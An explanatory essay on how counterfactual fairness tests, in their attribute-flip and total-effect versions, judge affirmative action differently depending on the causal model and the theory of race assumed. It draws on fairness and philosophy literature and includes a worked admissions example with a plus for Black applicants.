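# How counterfactual fairness tests can undercut affirmative action

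## Affirmative action, counterfactual tests and why they can conflict

Affirmative action takes race into account to raise a disadvantaged racial group's representation or chances of selection, for instance at a university or company. A counterfactual fairness test checks whether a decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another racial group. Courts, social scientists and computer scientists all use versions of this test, often to detect discrimination against minorities. Under the simplest version, affirmative action counts as discrimination wherever it has any effect. Under another version with the same name, the same policy can count as fair and even be required. The two versions differ in what the analyst assumes would have been different about the person besides race.

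### Forms and aims of affirmative action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001) defines the term a little more widely, as "positive steps taken to increase the representation of women and minorities" where institutions had historically excluded them. Some of these steps give no one preference. *Teaching Affirmative Action* (2018), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, separates procedural affirmative action, which treats identity as irrelevant, from preferential affirmative action, which takes it into account, and observes that only the preferential kind is controversial. Since the 1990s, the American debate has mostly been about racial preferences. Affirmative action is one kind of remedial programme, a class that includes any policy meant to repair racial injustice or its effects.

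The best-known form of affirmative action is preference in admissions. In the early 1970s the medical school of the University of California at Davis reserved sixteen of its hundred places for minority students. The Supreme Court ruled against that scheme in 1978, but Justice Powell's opinion allowed a university to treat race as a "plus" in an applicant's file. The University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions office set the plus at 20 points for every applicant from an underrepresented minority, until the Court struck down the practice in 2003. In 2023, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the Court struck down the race-conscious programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

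Hiring goals go back to a 1965 presidential order that required federal contractors to take "affirmative action". Under Labor Department rules from 1970, contractors had to identify where they employed too few minority workers and set numerical goals and timetables for closing the gap. Philosophers soon disagreed about whether such a goal amounts to a preference.

A contracting goal sets a share of public work for firms whose owners are disadvantaged. Jones Day's *Federal Government Removes Race- and Sex-Presumptions in Transportation Contracts* (2025) describes the largest American example, in highway, transit and airport projects that receive federal money. Under the rules for those projects, owners from certain racial groups were long presumed to be disadvantaged. In October 2025 the Department of Transportation dropped the presumption. The Congressional Research Service's *DOT Interim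 Final Rule on DBE Program* (2025) reports that the department considered the presumption a violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Targeted credit means lending to a class of people who would otherwise get no loan or get one on worse terms. American law allows it through special purpose credit programmes, in which lenders may use criteria that lending law otherwise forbids. Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* reports that the federal consumer finance regulator has now barred for-profit lenders from using race as a criterion in these programmes. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

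Defenders of affirmative action usually have one of three aims. The first is compensation for past discrimination. The second is equal opportunity, or a level playing field, which means offsetting unfair disadvantages that people face now. The third is diversity, or integration, which means bringing people of different racial groups into the same institutions for the good of those institutions or of society. As the Blog of the APA points out, a person can defend any one of these aims without the others.

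### Counterfactuals and causal diagrams

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had some fact been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) starts with two examples: the window would not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown a rock at it, and a university would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina. To judge whether any such statement is true, we decide which facts to keep as they are, change the one in question, and work out what follows.

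This is easy with the rock, because we can remove the throw and leave the rest of the afternoon as it was. With Nora, even the first step is hard, because we have to decide whether the imagined Nora keeps her grades, school, neighbourhood, parents and languages. Each answer describes a different person, and the university might admit some of them and reject others.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker answer such questions by looking at the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that similarity is vague, so two analysts who disagree about which worlds are closest can reach opposite verdicts on the same statement. The main alternative, and the usual approach in work on fairness, is to write down a causal model and derive the answer from it.

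A causal diagram is a drawing of such a model. Each point stands for something that varies from person to person. An arrow from one point to another represents the claim that the first directly affects the second, and a missing arrow represents the claim that it does not. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. In its diagram, aggressive driving causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Race has an arrow to red cars, because members of one group like them more, but none to aggressive driving or accidents. If the insurer prices by colour alone, that group pays more even though its members are no more likely to cause accidents.

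Leaving race out of the formula does not remove its influence, because car colour is correlated with race. Including race does help, at least when the relationships are linear. A red car is a weaker sign of aggressive driving in a group that likes red cars anyway, and an insurer that knows the driver's race can adjust for this. So the first paper on counterfactual fairness already contained a case in which treating people fairly meant taking their race into account.

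The result of a counterfactual fairness test is only as reliable as the causal diagram it uses. Kusner and colleagues call specifying a causal model "a strong assumption". If their diagram had also included an arrow from race to accidents, the pricing problem would have looked quite different.

### Two tests with one name

Kusner and colleagues count a decision as fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where the person belonged to a different demographic group. This is a total-effect test, because whatever is downstream of race in the causal diagram can change with it, and only the things that do not causally depend on race stay fixed. In their law school example, grades and entrance exam scores are downstream of race, so the imagined applicant of a different race may also have different grades and scores.

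Many practitioners learn a different test, an attribute-flip test, which changes the race on the record and nothing else. Google's *Fairness*, part of a course for people who build machine-learning systems, also uses admissions, but its two candidates are identical except for group membership, and the model passes if it treats them alike. Google's glossary likewise compares one person with another who is "identical to the first" apart from sensitive attributes. The test assumes that race can be taken away from a person and replaced while the rest of the person stays the same, an assumption one can call the removable-attribute view.

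Both tests are in current use. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the total-effect reading and says that counterfactual fairness corrects for the historical barriers each applicant faced, so far as the assumed causal diagram includes them. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which covers credit decisions, criticises the flip. Segregation ties race to neighbourhood, so an analyst who changes a borrower's race but keeps the postcode may create a combination that rarely occurs in the real population.

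The gap between the tests is widest in Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*. Their running example is admission by test score, with sex as the protected attribute. The test that changes sex and holds the score fixed they call "equal opportunities". The test of Kusner and colleagues, which lets the score change too, they call "affirmative action". No decision, they note, can pass both. The reason is simple enough. If belonging to a group lowers a person's score, then an office that treats equal scores equally passes the disadvantage on, and an office that makes up for the disadvantage has to treat equal scores unequally. (A lottery that ignored scores would escape, but few admissions offices want one.)

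### How the conflict arises

Suppose an admissions office rates each file on grades, scores and essays, then gives a plus to Black applicants. An analyst takes the file of a Black applicant who was narrowly admitted, changes the race to white, leaves everything else the same and runs the decision again. Without the plus, the rating falls below the line and the office rejects the applicant. This change in the decision counts as discrimination under the attribute-flip test. The same is true for a white applicant just below the line, whom the office would admit if the race were changed to Black.

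The analyst would find no discrimination in most files, because strong applicants get in with or without the plus and weak ones are rejected either way. The analyst finds discrimination in exactly those files where the plus decides the outcome, so an office could pass on every file only if its plus never changed a decision. The analyst can know this from the office's rules alone. Admissions data would show how many decisions depended on the plus, which matters to anyone judging the programme, but would not change the kind of result.

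The finding is true as far as it goes, since race on the file did decide the outcome. People also have good reason to trust the method, because it catches ordinary discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned Black- or white-sounding names, and the white names drew 50 percent more callbacks. The Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way about sex in 2020. It described the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different but for the protected trait, as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Someone who accepts the colour-blind principle, that institutions should never treat people differently because of race even to help a disadvantaged group, will see no reason to drop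 the method when the person who loses out is white.

The analyst has to choose which way of treating applicants counts as neutral, because the flip test does not supply that baseline. Changing an applicant's race while holding the rest of the file fixed in effect treats an office that gives no plus for race as neutral. An analyst whose diagram has race affecting schooling, and schooling affecting scores, would choose differently. The Black applicant's white counterpart then has a stronger file, and an office with no plus may admit the counterpart and reject the applicant. That office fails a total-effect test, while one whose plus closes the gap passes. A plus larger than the gap also fails. The verdict therefore depends on how much race has weakened the applicant's file, which is hard to estimate and likely to be disputed.

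The programme's aim also matters. Those who defend affirmative action as compensation or equal opportunity make a counterfactual claim about how people would have fared without the injustice, which a total-effect test can at least represent. A university that seeks diversity because students learn more in a racially mixed class is neither making such a claim nor correcting anyone's score, and both tests omit its reason.

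### The question put to practitioners

At a conference on fairness and accountability in March 2021, Kasirzadeh (University of Toronto and Australian National University) and Smart (Google) presented the issue to people who build machine-learning systems. Their main argument is that varying race in a model may commit the modeller to treating race as a biological attribute, a view they regard as scientifically outdated. They offer practitioners a table of questions to answer before using counterfactuals, from what the social categories are to how the analyst decides which worlds are similar, but do not ask them to give up counterfactuals altogether.

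The last question is whether the chosen view of race gets in the way of combating racial injustice. In the text accompanying the table, Kasirzadeh and Smart ask more concretely whether the view might generate harms for "some affirmative action plans". They then move on to their summary without saying which view of race would do the damage, or how a modelling assumption would hurt an actual programme.

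Kasirzadeh and Smart's earlier remarks suggest part of an answer. They report that social constructivists, who think that history and power made races what they are, want to keep the concept of race partly for the sake of affirmative action. If a test uses a concept of race that leaves out this history, its model omits the reason for the programme, and the plus looks like an arbitrary bonus for a surface trait. This explanation fits the attribute-flip test well but the total-effect test less well, because the total-effect test can include some of the history as arrows from race to schooling and scores. Kasirzadeh and Smart blur this difference when they describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the individual the same, although they also ask how anyone knows which things are causally independent of race.

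*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) left race out of its analysis and cited Kasirzadeh and Smart among those who question whether a racial counterfactual can be interpreted at all.

### The choices an analyst has to make

To run a counterfactual fairness test on a remedial programme, an analyst must first say what race is, because that determines what it would mean to change it. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the résumé experiment, asking why the experimenter should vary only the name if a person's education and work history are bound up with race. An analyst can answer that the experiment concerns perceived race, the race an employer believes the applicant to have. That answer is reasonable for a hiring manager's snap judgment, but it covers much less of what a remedial programme aims to repair.

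A counterfactual test also requires deciding what changes along with race and what stays the same. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Lily Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student at a mostly Black high school, and asks who his white counterpart Greg would be. Greg might attend the same school and have the same grades, or have better grades that reflect the gap between Black and white students there. He might instead attend the mostly white school nearby, with grades adjusted by the national gap. Records can show the size of each gap, but as Hu says, they cannot show which one is fair to Jamal. An analyst may also decide that only some effects of race are acceptable grounds for a decision. This leads to path-specific fairness, which allows race to influence the decision only through those effects.

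Estimation begins only then, and it requires a diagram, a set of records and a way to fill in hypothetical grades and scores. Next, the analyst, or more often a court, has to decide whether the measured effect breaks the law, which depends on the statute and the reasons the institution gives. The moral judgment is a separate step and needs a baseline. An analyst who hasn't named one will already have adopted the baseline implied by the choice of counterpart.

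## Stating what race is taken to be

To find out whether a university would have admitted Nora had she not been Latina, an analyst needs some idea of what being Latina consists of, because that is what has to change in the comparison. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what race is. Four views matter here, and "the same person, of another race" means something different under each.

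### Four views of race

On the oldest view, race is biological ancestry. People fall into a few groups, whose members inherit features such as skin colour and hair texture from ancestors who lived in the same part of the world. Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that these divisions usually served conquest or enslavement, and that scientists and philosophers have disputed the biology at length. Mossé and colleagues describe a weaker version that survives, on which genetically significant groups might exist even though no trait belongs to every member of a group and to nobody else. On either version, Nora would have different genes or ancestors if she were of another race.

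Sceptics think the biological account of race fails and conclude that there are no races. If they are right, the question about Nora, taken literally, has no good answer, much as there is no good answer to how a woman on trial for witchcraft would have fared had she not been a witch. But a sceptic can instead ask how the university would have treated Nora if nobody there had believed she was Latina. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, add that sceptics can still speak of racialised groups, which are groups that other people treat as races.

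Social constructivists hold that races are real but that people made them. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) traces American racial categories to slavery and colonisation, and then to immigration laws, segregated housing and schools, and the hoarding of good jobs. These practices turned certain physical features into signs of social rank.

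Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, gives an influential constructivist definition of race. It is meant to help in the fight against injustice, rather than to report what people ordinarily mean by the word. Haslanger defines races as the social positions of people whom others mark for privilege or subordination because of features, real or imagined, that supposedly show where their ancestors came from. A society without a racial hierarchy would therefore have no races in this sense, however different its members looked. Haslanger (2013), replying to critics, lists the objection that race is not hierarchical. On this definition, a Nora of another race would be someone whom society had placed differently, perhaps with another school, another neighbourhood and other expectations from strangers. It is hard to say which of these differences would be part of her race and which would be effects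 of it.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, offer a version of constructivism for empirical work, which treats race as a bundle of elements that researchers can separate. These include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status, according to a summary quoted by Wasow (2015) in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*. A researcher can then ask how the university would have treated Nora if she had a different surname or accent, without having to imagine her as being of another race in every respect. Sen and Wasow propose two study designs. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, and the other compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element.

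But the bundle has no clear boundary. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that Sen and Wasow say little about which elements belong in it or how they relate to the whole. Sen and Wasow therefore cannot explain why we can learn about race, and not just about names, by changing the name on a résumé.

The choice among these views matters for affirmative action because it affects how much disadvantage a test can detect. In the United States, a child's race is correlated with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood. According to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, whether a racial counterfactual should correct for those differences depends on the theory of race. A constructivist has some reason to say it should, since the history that made the races also made the neighbourhoods unequal. Someone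 who thinks race is biological would say that the neighbourhood only accompanies the genes, so changing the genes would not change it. A total-effect test built on the biological view could therefore find that an admissions office's plus overcorrects, when a test built on constructivism would find it about right. Kasirzadeh and Smart raise the possibility that a view of race could harm an affirmative action plan, and this is one way it could happen.

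### The argument by elimination

Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that counterfactual fairness fits only the biological view of race. They leave the bundle view aside and rule out two of the three views they consider. They rule out scepticism because a test cannot change a category that does not exist. They rule out constructivism because, as they read it, the 

category exists to fight injustice and "arguably" cannot vary apart from that fight. The remaining view treats race as a biological attribute, which they think could exaggerate associations that injustice created. They qualify their conclusion with "perhaps", and every step of the argument does leave room for doubt.

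A sceptic who thinks there are no races can still run a counterfactual test by changing what the decision-maker believes about a person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, illustrate this with an invented society that divides people into witches and "muggles". A visiting anthropologist shows the locals a woman who mutters and waves a stick, either with a pointy hat and warts or without them, and records whether they scream. The anthropologist has to know what the locals believe about witches but does not have to believe in witches herself. The sceptic can study racial discrimination in the same way.

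The step against constructivism rests on a confusion between the purpose of a concept and the things it applies to. We may want the concept of a citizen to settle who can vote, but we can still sensibly ask how a particular citizen would have fared as a foreigner. Haslanger's social positions are similar, since a society could have placed Nora elsewhere in its hierarchy. Kasirzadeh and Smart themselves say the history behind racial categories could have gone very differently.

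Constructivists have a better objection, that race is too entangled with the rest of a person's life to change alone. This is a strong objection to the attribute-flip test. It is weaker against the total-effect test, which lets much of the rest change too, although the diagram still has to represent race and schooling as separate variables.

The list of three positions also leaves out some views, and Kasirzadeh and Smart call their own review "by no means exhaustive". Sen and Wasow are constructivists who think researchers can manipulate parts of race. One of the rival views Haslanger answers is that race is both biological and social.

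The biological view also has a problem. If Nora's race is her ancestry, then changing it means giving her different ancestors, and it seems that a child of different parents would not be Nora. So the view that remains after the others are ruled out may suit counterfactual tests worse than constructivism does.

The attribute-flip test requires that a person's race can be changed without changing anything else about them, whatever race is taken to be. The National Research Council, in a report on measuring discrimination that Kohler-Hausmann criticises, explained the idea with Dr Seuss's Sneetches, creatures who are outcasts unless they have a star stamped on them. The star is not biological, but it could be added or removed without altering anything else about the Sneetch. People can treat race as removable in this way whether they take it to be genes, skin colour or a box on a form. Kasirzadeh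 and Smart object to this assumption, and their objection holds whether or not the analyst believes in biological races.

### Whether race can be a cause

Some statisticians doubted that race could be a cause at all long before anyone tested algorithms for fairness. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), quotes Paul Holland's 1986 slogan, "No causation without manipulation". For Holland, a cause is something that could be a treatment in an experiment, even an experiment too difficult or too cruel to carry out. He thought a drug could therefore be a cause but race could not, because changing a person's race would make them somebody else. *Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) reports that Holland, who was white, thought it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

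Marcellesi rejects both the rule and its application to race. Holland also denied that a pupil's achievement in primary school could be a treatment, yet it plainly affects which secondary school the pupil goes to. The rule therefore excludes some real causes. A counterfactual about race needs only a possible situation in which the person is of another race, whether or not an experiment could bring it about.

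Marcellesi nonetheless describes an experiment in which scientists, thirty days after conception, randomly assign genes to embryos by genetic engineering and assign surroundings by swapping the embryos between mothers. This would be immoral and is beyond present science, but it seems to break no law of nature. Marcellesi concedes that the experiment would not change a person's race if race depends on who one's biological parents are, so the reply is weakest against the ancestry view.

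Marcellesi argues that race is a cause by imagining a society with one employer and two racial groups, A and B, whose members have the same degrees, experience and skills. Every A earns 30 percent less than a B in an equivalent job. The obvious explanation is that an A earns less because she is an A and the employer thinks less of As' work. If she had been a B, she would have earned more. Anyone who denies that race is a cause has to explain the gap in some other way.

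The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal models that underlie much of the work on fairness. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe his position, an analyst can define the effect of race by imagining an intervention that sets race to another value, whether or not anyone could actually change a person's race. This makes the calculation possible, but the analyst still has to say what the value stands for and what else changes with it.

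Weinberger thinks the important question is whether race can vary while a person's other properties stay fixed, and that the worry about personal identity misses this point. If race cannot vary in this way, saying that it caused an outcome is no different from saying that it was evidence for the outcome. Weinberger also objects that an intervention like Marcellesi's answers the wrong question for a job candidate whom an employer recently rejected, because she is not asking how she would have fared had she lived her whole life as someone of another race. But that is close to the right question for someone who defends affirmative action as compensation, and a total-effect test is meant to answer a version of it.

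### Discrimination as a thick concept

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulation "has proceeded on the wrong terms", because even if an experimenter could switch someone's race at will, the experiment would not detect discrimination by itself. This is because discrimination is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an act. "Cowardly" and "brutal" are also thick concepts, while "bad" is a thin one because it judges an act without describing it. For Kohler-Hausmann, an act or policy is discriminatory if it relies on, or helps to maintain, some part of what makes up a social category such as race, and deserves moral condemnation for doing so.

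Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island where the upper class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could give a cape and a stick to a non-Royal and watch people step aside. But to call the custom debasement rather than just a local way of sharing narrow pavements, she has to know what a Royal is. That means knowing who holds the good jobs, who defines good taste and why the stick counts as a sceptre.

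Kohler-Hausmann calls this a constitutive explanation. It explains what something does by what it consists of, as when we say a glass broke because it was fragile. To call the custom discriminatory, the anthropologist also needs a moral view of how Royals and non-Royals should treat each other.

Weinberger replies that giving someone a cape is a perfectly good test of whether people treat Royals differently. That seems right, and it limits what Kohler-Hausmann's argument can show. A candidate's complaint of racial discrimination is hard to sustain if the employer would have rejected her whatever her race, so it is difficult to avoid asking whether race affected the decision. But showing that it did is not enough to establish discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments produce evidence of discrimination, and says they do so because people already share the moral conviction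 that applicants with the same credentials ought to get the same response.

Few people would dispute that it is wrong for race to change the decision when an employer throws out applications with Black-sounding names. With affirmative action, the two sides disagree about whether it is wrong. The attribute-flip test shows that race changed the decision, which both sides already knew. To conclude that the change was wrongful, a supporter of the colour-blind principle adds a moral premise that a supporter of the programme denies.

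Kohler-Hausmann goes further, arguing that constructivists can coherently read antidiscrimination law only as a project to change what racial categories mean. But the article leaves the theory of what is fair in a "black box", to be filled in later. People who want to change those meanings can still disagree about whether racial preferences help.

### Changing only perceived race

The usual reply to these difficulties is to change what the decision-maker believes about a person's race, not the person's race itself. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, recommend this for two reasons. First, a researcher cannot assign a race to a defendant but can often vary what a decision-maker takes the defendant's race to be. Second, the treatment happens at a specific moment, when the decision-maker perceives the person's race. The researcher can therefore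 hold fixed whatever came earlier without holding constant something the treatment altered.

Kusner and colleagues also appeal to perceived race to defend counterfactual fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this does not solve the problem, because people who disagree about what race is will also disagree about what it means to perceive race.

Marcellesi finds the move to perception rather ad hoc. If perceived race explains wages, why not replace education with perceived education too? When there are many employers, it is also unclear whose perceptions would explain an average wage gap. If employers respond to skin colour, which matches race only imperfectly, they may be discriminating by colour rather than race.

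A court case gives the perception account some support. Nathanial Burrage, a Black employee of FedEx, quit and sued after anti-Mexican harassment at work. The court sided with FedEx because, it held, federal employment law did not protect people whom others wrongly perceive to be of some national origin. Other courts have protected such people. Singh and Wodak argue that the harassment is explained by what Burrage's colleagues believed about him, not by his actual race. They ask why we should explain the ordinary case, in which the belief is true, any differently. An employer who rejects an applicant named Jamal on the assumption that he is Black does the same thing for the same reason even if Jamal is white. If they are right, racial discrimination is not a good argument that races exist, and people who doubt that races exist can recognise discrimination as easily as anyone else.

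For remedial programmes, the problem with perceived race is that it leaves out any effect of earlier discrimination on qualifications. Weinberger discusses a simple diagram of hiring, taken from Pearl, with two routes from race to a job. One runs through qualifications, because earlier discrimination may have kept a candidate from acquiring them. The other runs directly from race to the employer's decision. An employer's perception of race today can explain the direct route, but not why the candidate has these qualifications. A test of perceived race will therefore detect the plus an admissions office gives an applicant, which depends on what the office believes about the applicant's race, but miss the disadvantage that the plus should offset.

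### What a prosecutor perceives

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant the shift from race to perceived race and ask what perceiving someone's race includes. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. To isolate the effect of race on such decisions, researchers usually compare Black and white defendants who are similar in factors such as criminal record and socioeconomic status.

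The researchers may be assuming that seeing a defendant as Black involves no beliefs about income or criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this implausible, and cite studies in which Black-sounding names alone prompted beliefs about both. Or the researchers may accept that such beliefs are part of perceiving race, and cancel them out because they think a fair comparison requires it. In that case they are relying on a moral judgment about which defendants deserve the same treatment, and they cannot get that judgment from a statistical method.

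The same fact in a file can mean different things depending on the defendant's race. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant both have no prior arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people have a higher lifetime risk of arrest may find the Black defendant's clean record surprising and the white defendant's ordinary. If police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor will probably find the white defendant's presence there unexpected. Giving the two files the same entry therefore makes the defendants alike in one way and different in another. Race can also affect how people interpret an act. In one psychological study, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

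Hu and Kohler-Hausmann express this by changing the usual notation. The standard model compares Y(D = b, X = x) with Y(D = w, X = x), where Y is the charging decision, D is perceived race (b for Black, w for white) and X is everything else in the file. Writing X = x on both sides suggests that the prosecutor sees the same record twice, next to a different race each time. But the prosecutor always sees the record as belonging to a particular person and never reacts to x alone, so they replace X with a single variable, DX, which takes the value bx for a Black defendant with that record and wx for a white one.

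This changes what it means to call something a confounder, a factor that distorts a comparison unless the researcher controls for it. If beliefs about income are part of perceiving race, a researcher who controls for income removes part of the effect of race from the estimate. That may be right if prosecutors are entitled to act on such beliefs, but otherwise the estimate omits some of the discrimination.

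An earlier study by Kohler-Hausmann found that, among people arrested on the same misdemeanour charges with the same number of prior arrests, prosecutors charged white people more often than Black people. On the standard account, this is evidence of discrimination against white people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that such a result can't show discrimination until we decide how prosecutors ought to treat the two groups. Perhaps a prosecutor may give a Black person's prior arrest less weight because discriminatory policing and poor neighbourhoods raise Black people's risk of arrest. An admissions officer reasons in much the same way when giving a Black applicant more credit for the same score because Black applicants tend to have faced more obstacles. White applicants with that score will then get in less often than Black applicants.

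The same argument can also be used against the Black defendant. Another prosecutor might suspect that his clean record shows only that he has avoided getting caught. Both prosecutors interpret the record in light of his race, and we need a theory of fair treatment to conclude that only one of them is right to do so.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state their moral premise openly. They do not want researchers to stop running these studies, and they do not reject the moral conclusions of much of the existing work. A defender of the standard method can state the premise quite easily, by saying that people with the same record should get the same treatment. Critics can then argue with that premise directly instead of arguing about control variables.

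### Race as a signal

Weinberger tries to keep causal tests without reducing race to what an employer perceives. A name on a résumé reliably signals race. Experimenters replace it with a name the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other group, and see whether the employer's response changes. The applicant's race stays the same, but the experiment still measures an effect of race, because employers respond to the name only as a signal of race.

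Weinberger compares this to the art market. One could find out what authenticity is worth by describing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. It is a social fact that buyers prize authenticity, but being authentic is different from being labeled authentic. So a constructivist can treat race as more than its signals and still test the effects of race by changing those signals.

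The method works best when there are few signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a version in which actors of the opposite sex copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many people in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. A smile meant something different on a man, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. But once an experimenter starts to adjust gestures, it is hard to know how much to change. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals is endless, claims about discrimination have no clear causal meaning.

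A job interview is more like the debate than the résumé. A university application falls in between, because it is easy to change the checkbox for race but hard to change an essay about growing up in a Black church.

Weinberger defends causal tests partly because the law needs them. Employers are usually free to reject a candidate out of plain dislike, so enforcing a law against racial discrimination requires distinguishing such rejections from rejections because of race. But Weinberger agrees with the critics that the tests depend on moral choices. Anyone who counts only the direct effect of race on hiring as discrimination assumes that an employer may fairly use qualifications, even where earlier discrimination has affected them.

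### What a theory of race leaves open

None of these theories settles whether affirmative action is right. Constructivists often support it, but they can also oppose it on the ground that official classification helped create races and may now help preserve them. A sceptic can favour a programme for people who have suffered because others wrongly took them to be a race, so scepticism does not imply, as Kasirzadeh and Smart take it to, that institutions should disregard race entirely. The philosopher Charles Mills, whom Singh and Wodak quote, thought that the ontology of race "matters less than one might think for the moral issue".

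Even someone who believes in biological races can support compensation for the descendants of enslaved people, because the case for it rests on the wrong of slavery, not on biology. A researcher who thinks of race as a bundle of elements can consistently prefer to target one of them, such as neighbourhood, or decide that they do most harm in combination and that a programme has to consider race as a whole.

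Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that non-discrimination sometimes requires race to affect a decision, but they leave the full defence of this principle to later work. They complain that the experts for both sides in the Harvard case spoke of racial "tips" and "penalties" without mentioning the baseline they were measuring from. A better theory of race would have helped those experts decide which traits to hold fixed, but they would still have needed a view about what Harvard owed its applicants.

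## Choosing what changes and what stays fixed

The result of a counterfactual fairness test can depend heavily on which of an applicant's traits change along with race. Suppose every applicant to a school has a level of merit, U, that race does not affect. White applicants' test scores equal their merit. Black applicants' scores are 8 points below their merit because of worse schools and other effects of discrimination. The admissions office adds 5 points to Black applicants' scores and admits anyone whose total is at least 70. Maya, a Black applicant with a merit of 74, scores 66 and is admitted with a total of 71.

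### Two white versions of one applicant

Under an attribute-flip test, Maya's white version still scores 66 but no longer gets the plus, so the office rejects her and the plus counts as discrimination. Under a total-effect test, her white version scores 74 and gets in, as Maya does, so the decision passes. Without the plus, the office would reject Maya at 66 but still admit her white version at 74, and the decision would fail this test.

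A plus of 5 fails the total-effect test for some applicants. A Black applicant with a merit of 72 scores 64 and reaches only 69 with the plus, while the applicant's white version scores 72 and gets in. A plus of exactly 8 passes for every applicant. With a plus of 10, the office admits Black applicants whose merit is between 68 and 70, although it would reject their white versions.

| Plus | Merit of Black applicants who fail the attribute-flip test | Merit of Black applicants who fail the total-effect test |
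|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 70 to below 78 |
| 5 | 73 to below 78 | 70 to below 73 |
| 8 | 70 to below 78 | none |
| 10 | 68 to below 78 | 68 to below 70 |

The two tests can be seen as changing race at different times. Rahmattalabi (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, says an analyst has to specify both the timing and the nature of the change. The flip test in effect changes Maya's race on the day she applies, and the total-effect test changes it at birth. An analyst could also choose a date in between, such as her first day of high school. If she had already lost half of the 8 points by then, she would keep the other half, score 70 and just get in.

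### The formal definition

Kusner and colleagues write A for protected attributes such as race, X for the rest of a person's record, U for background factors that nothing else in the model causes, and Ŷ for the prediction or decision. Let Ŷ(a) be the decision that results when race is set to a. In this slightly simplified notation, a decision rule is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

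for every record x, every race a, every alternative race a′ and every possible decision y. Both sides describe the same person, who actually has race a and record x. On the left her race stays as it is, and on the right it changes to a′.

Kasirzadeh and Smart print this formula with A = a′ as the condition on the right-hand side, probably by mistake. With that condition, the right-hand side describes people who really are of the other race and have the same record, so the formula only requires the office to treat equal records alike. This is the attribute-flip test, which compares Maya with a white applicant who scored 66 and whose merit is 66.

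Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the test as keeping everything else about a person the same, which fits the formula as printed. Kohler-Hausmann describes the counterfactual model as a treatment applied to "otherwise identical units". That is accurate for résumé experiments, but not for a definition that fixes only what race does not cause. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues warn against confusing a change within one person with a comparison between two people who have the same record. A fair rule can treat those two people differently. With a plus of 8, for example, the office admits Maya and rejects the white applicant who also scored 66.

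The confusion is understandable because Judea Pearl also described the narrower test. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* quotes his view that an employment discrimination case depends on what the employer would have done had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same". Some recent auditors narrow the test deliberately. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes neutralising the signs of protected traits in an application and measuring how the score changes. This method requires access to query the scoring system but no causal model. It would detect Maya's plus but miss her 8 lost points.

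To compute the right-hand side of the formula, an analyst goes through three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers the background factors from the record. Maya is Black and scored 66, so her merit must be 74.
2. **Action** replaces whatever determined her race in the model with the value "white" and leaves the other equations alone.
3. **Prediction** runs the model forward from there. A white applicant with a merit of 74 scores 74, gets no plus and gets in.

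If the record does not determine merit exactly, abduction yields a probability distribution over possible values of merit, and the analyst uses the whole distribution in the remaining steps.

Kusner and colleagues then prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that race does not cause, directly or indirectly. Changing race in the model changes only race and its effects, so a prediction computed from anything else stays the same. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a predictor can also use things that race causes if race's effects on the prediction cancel out.

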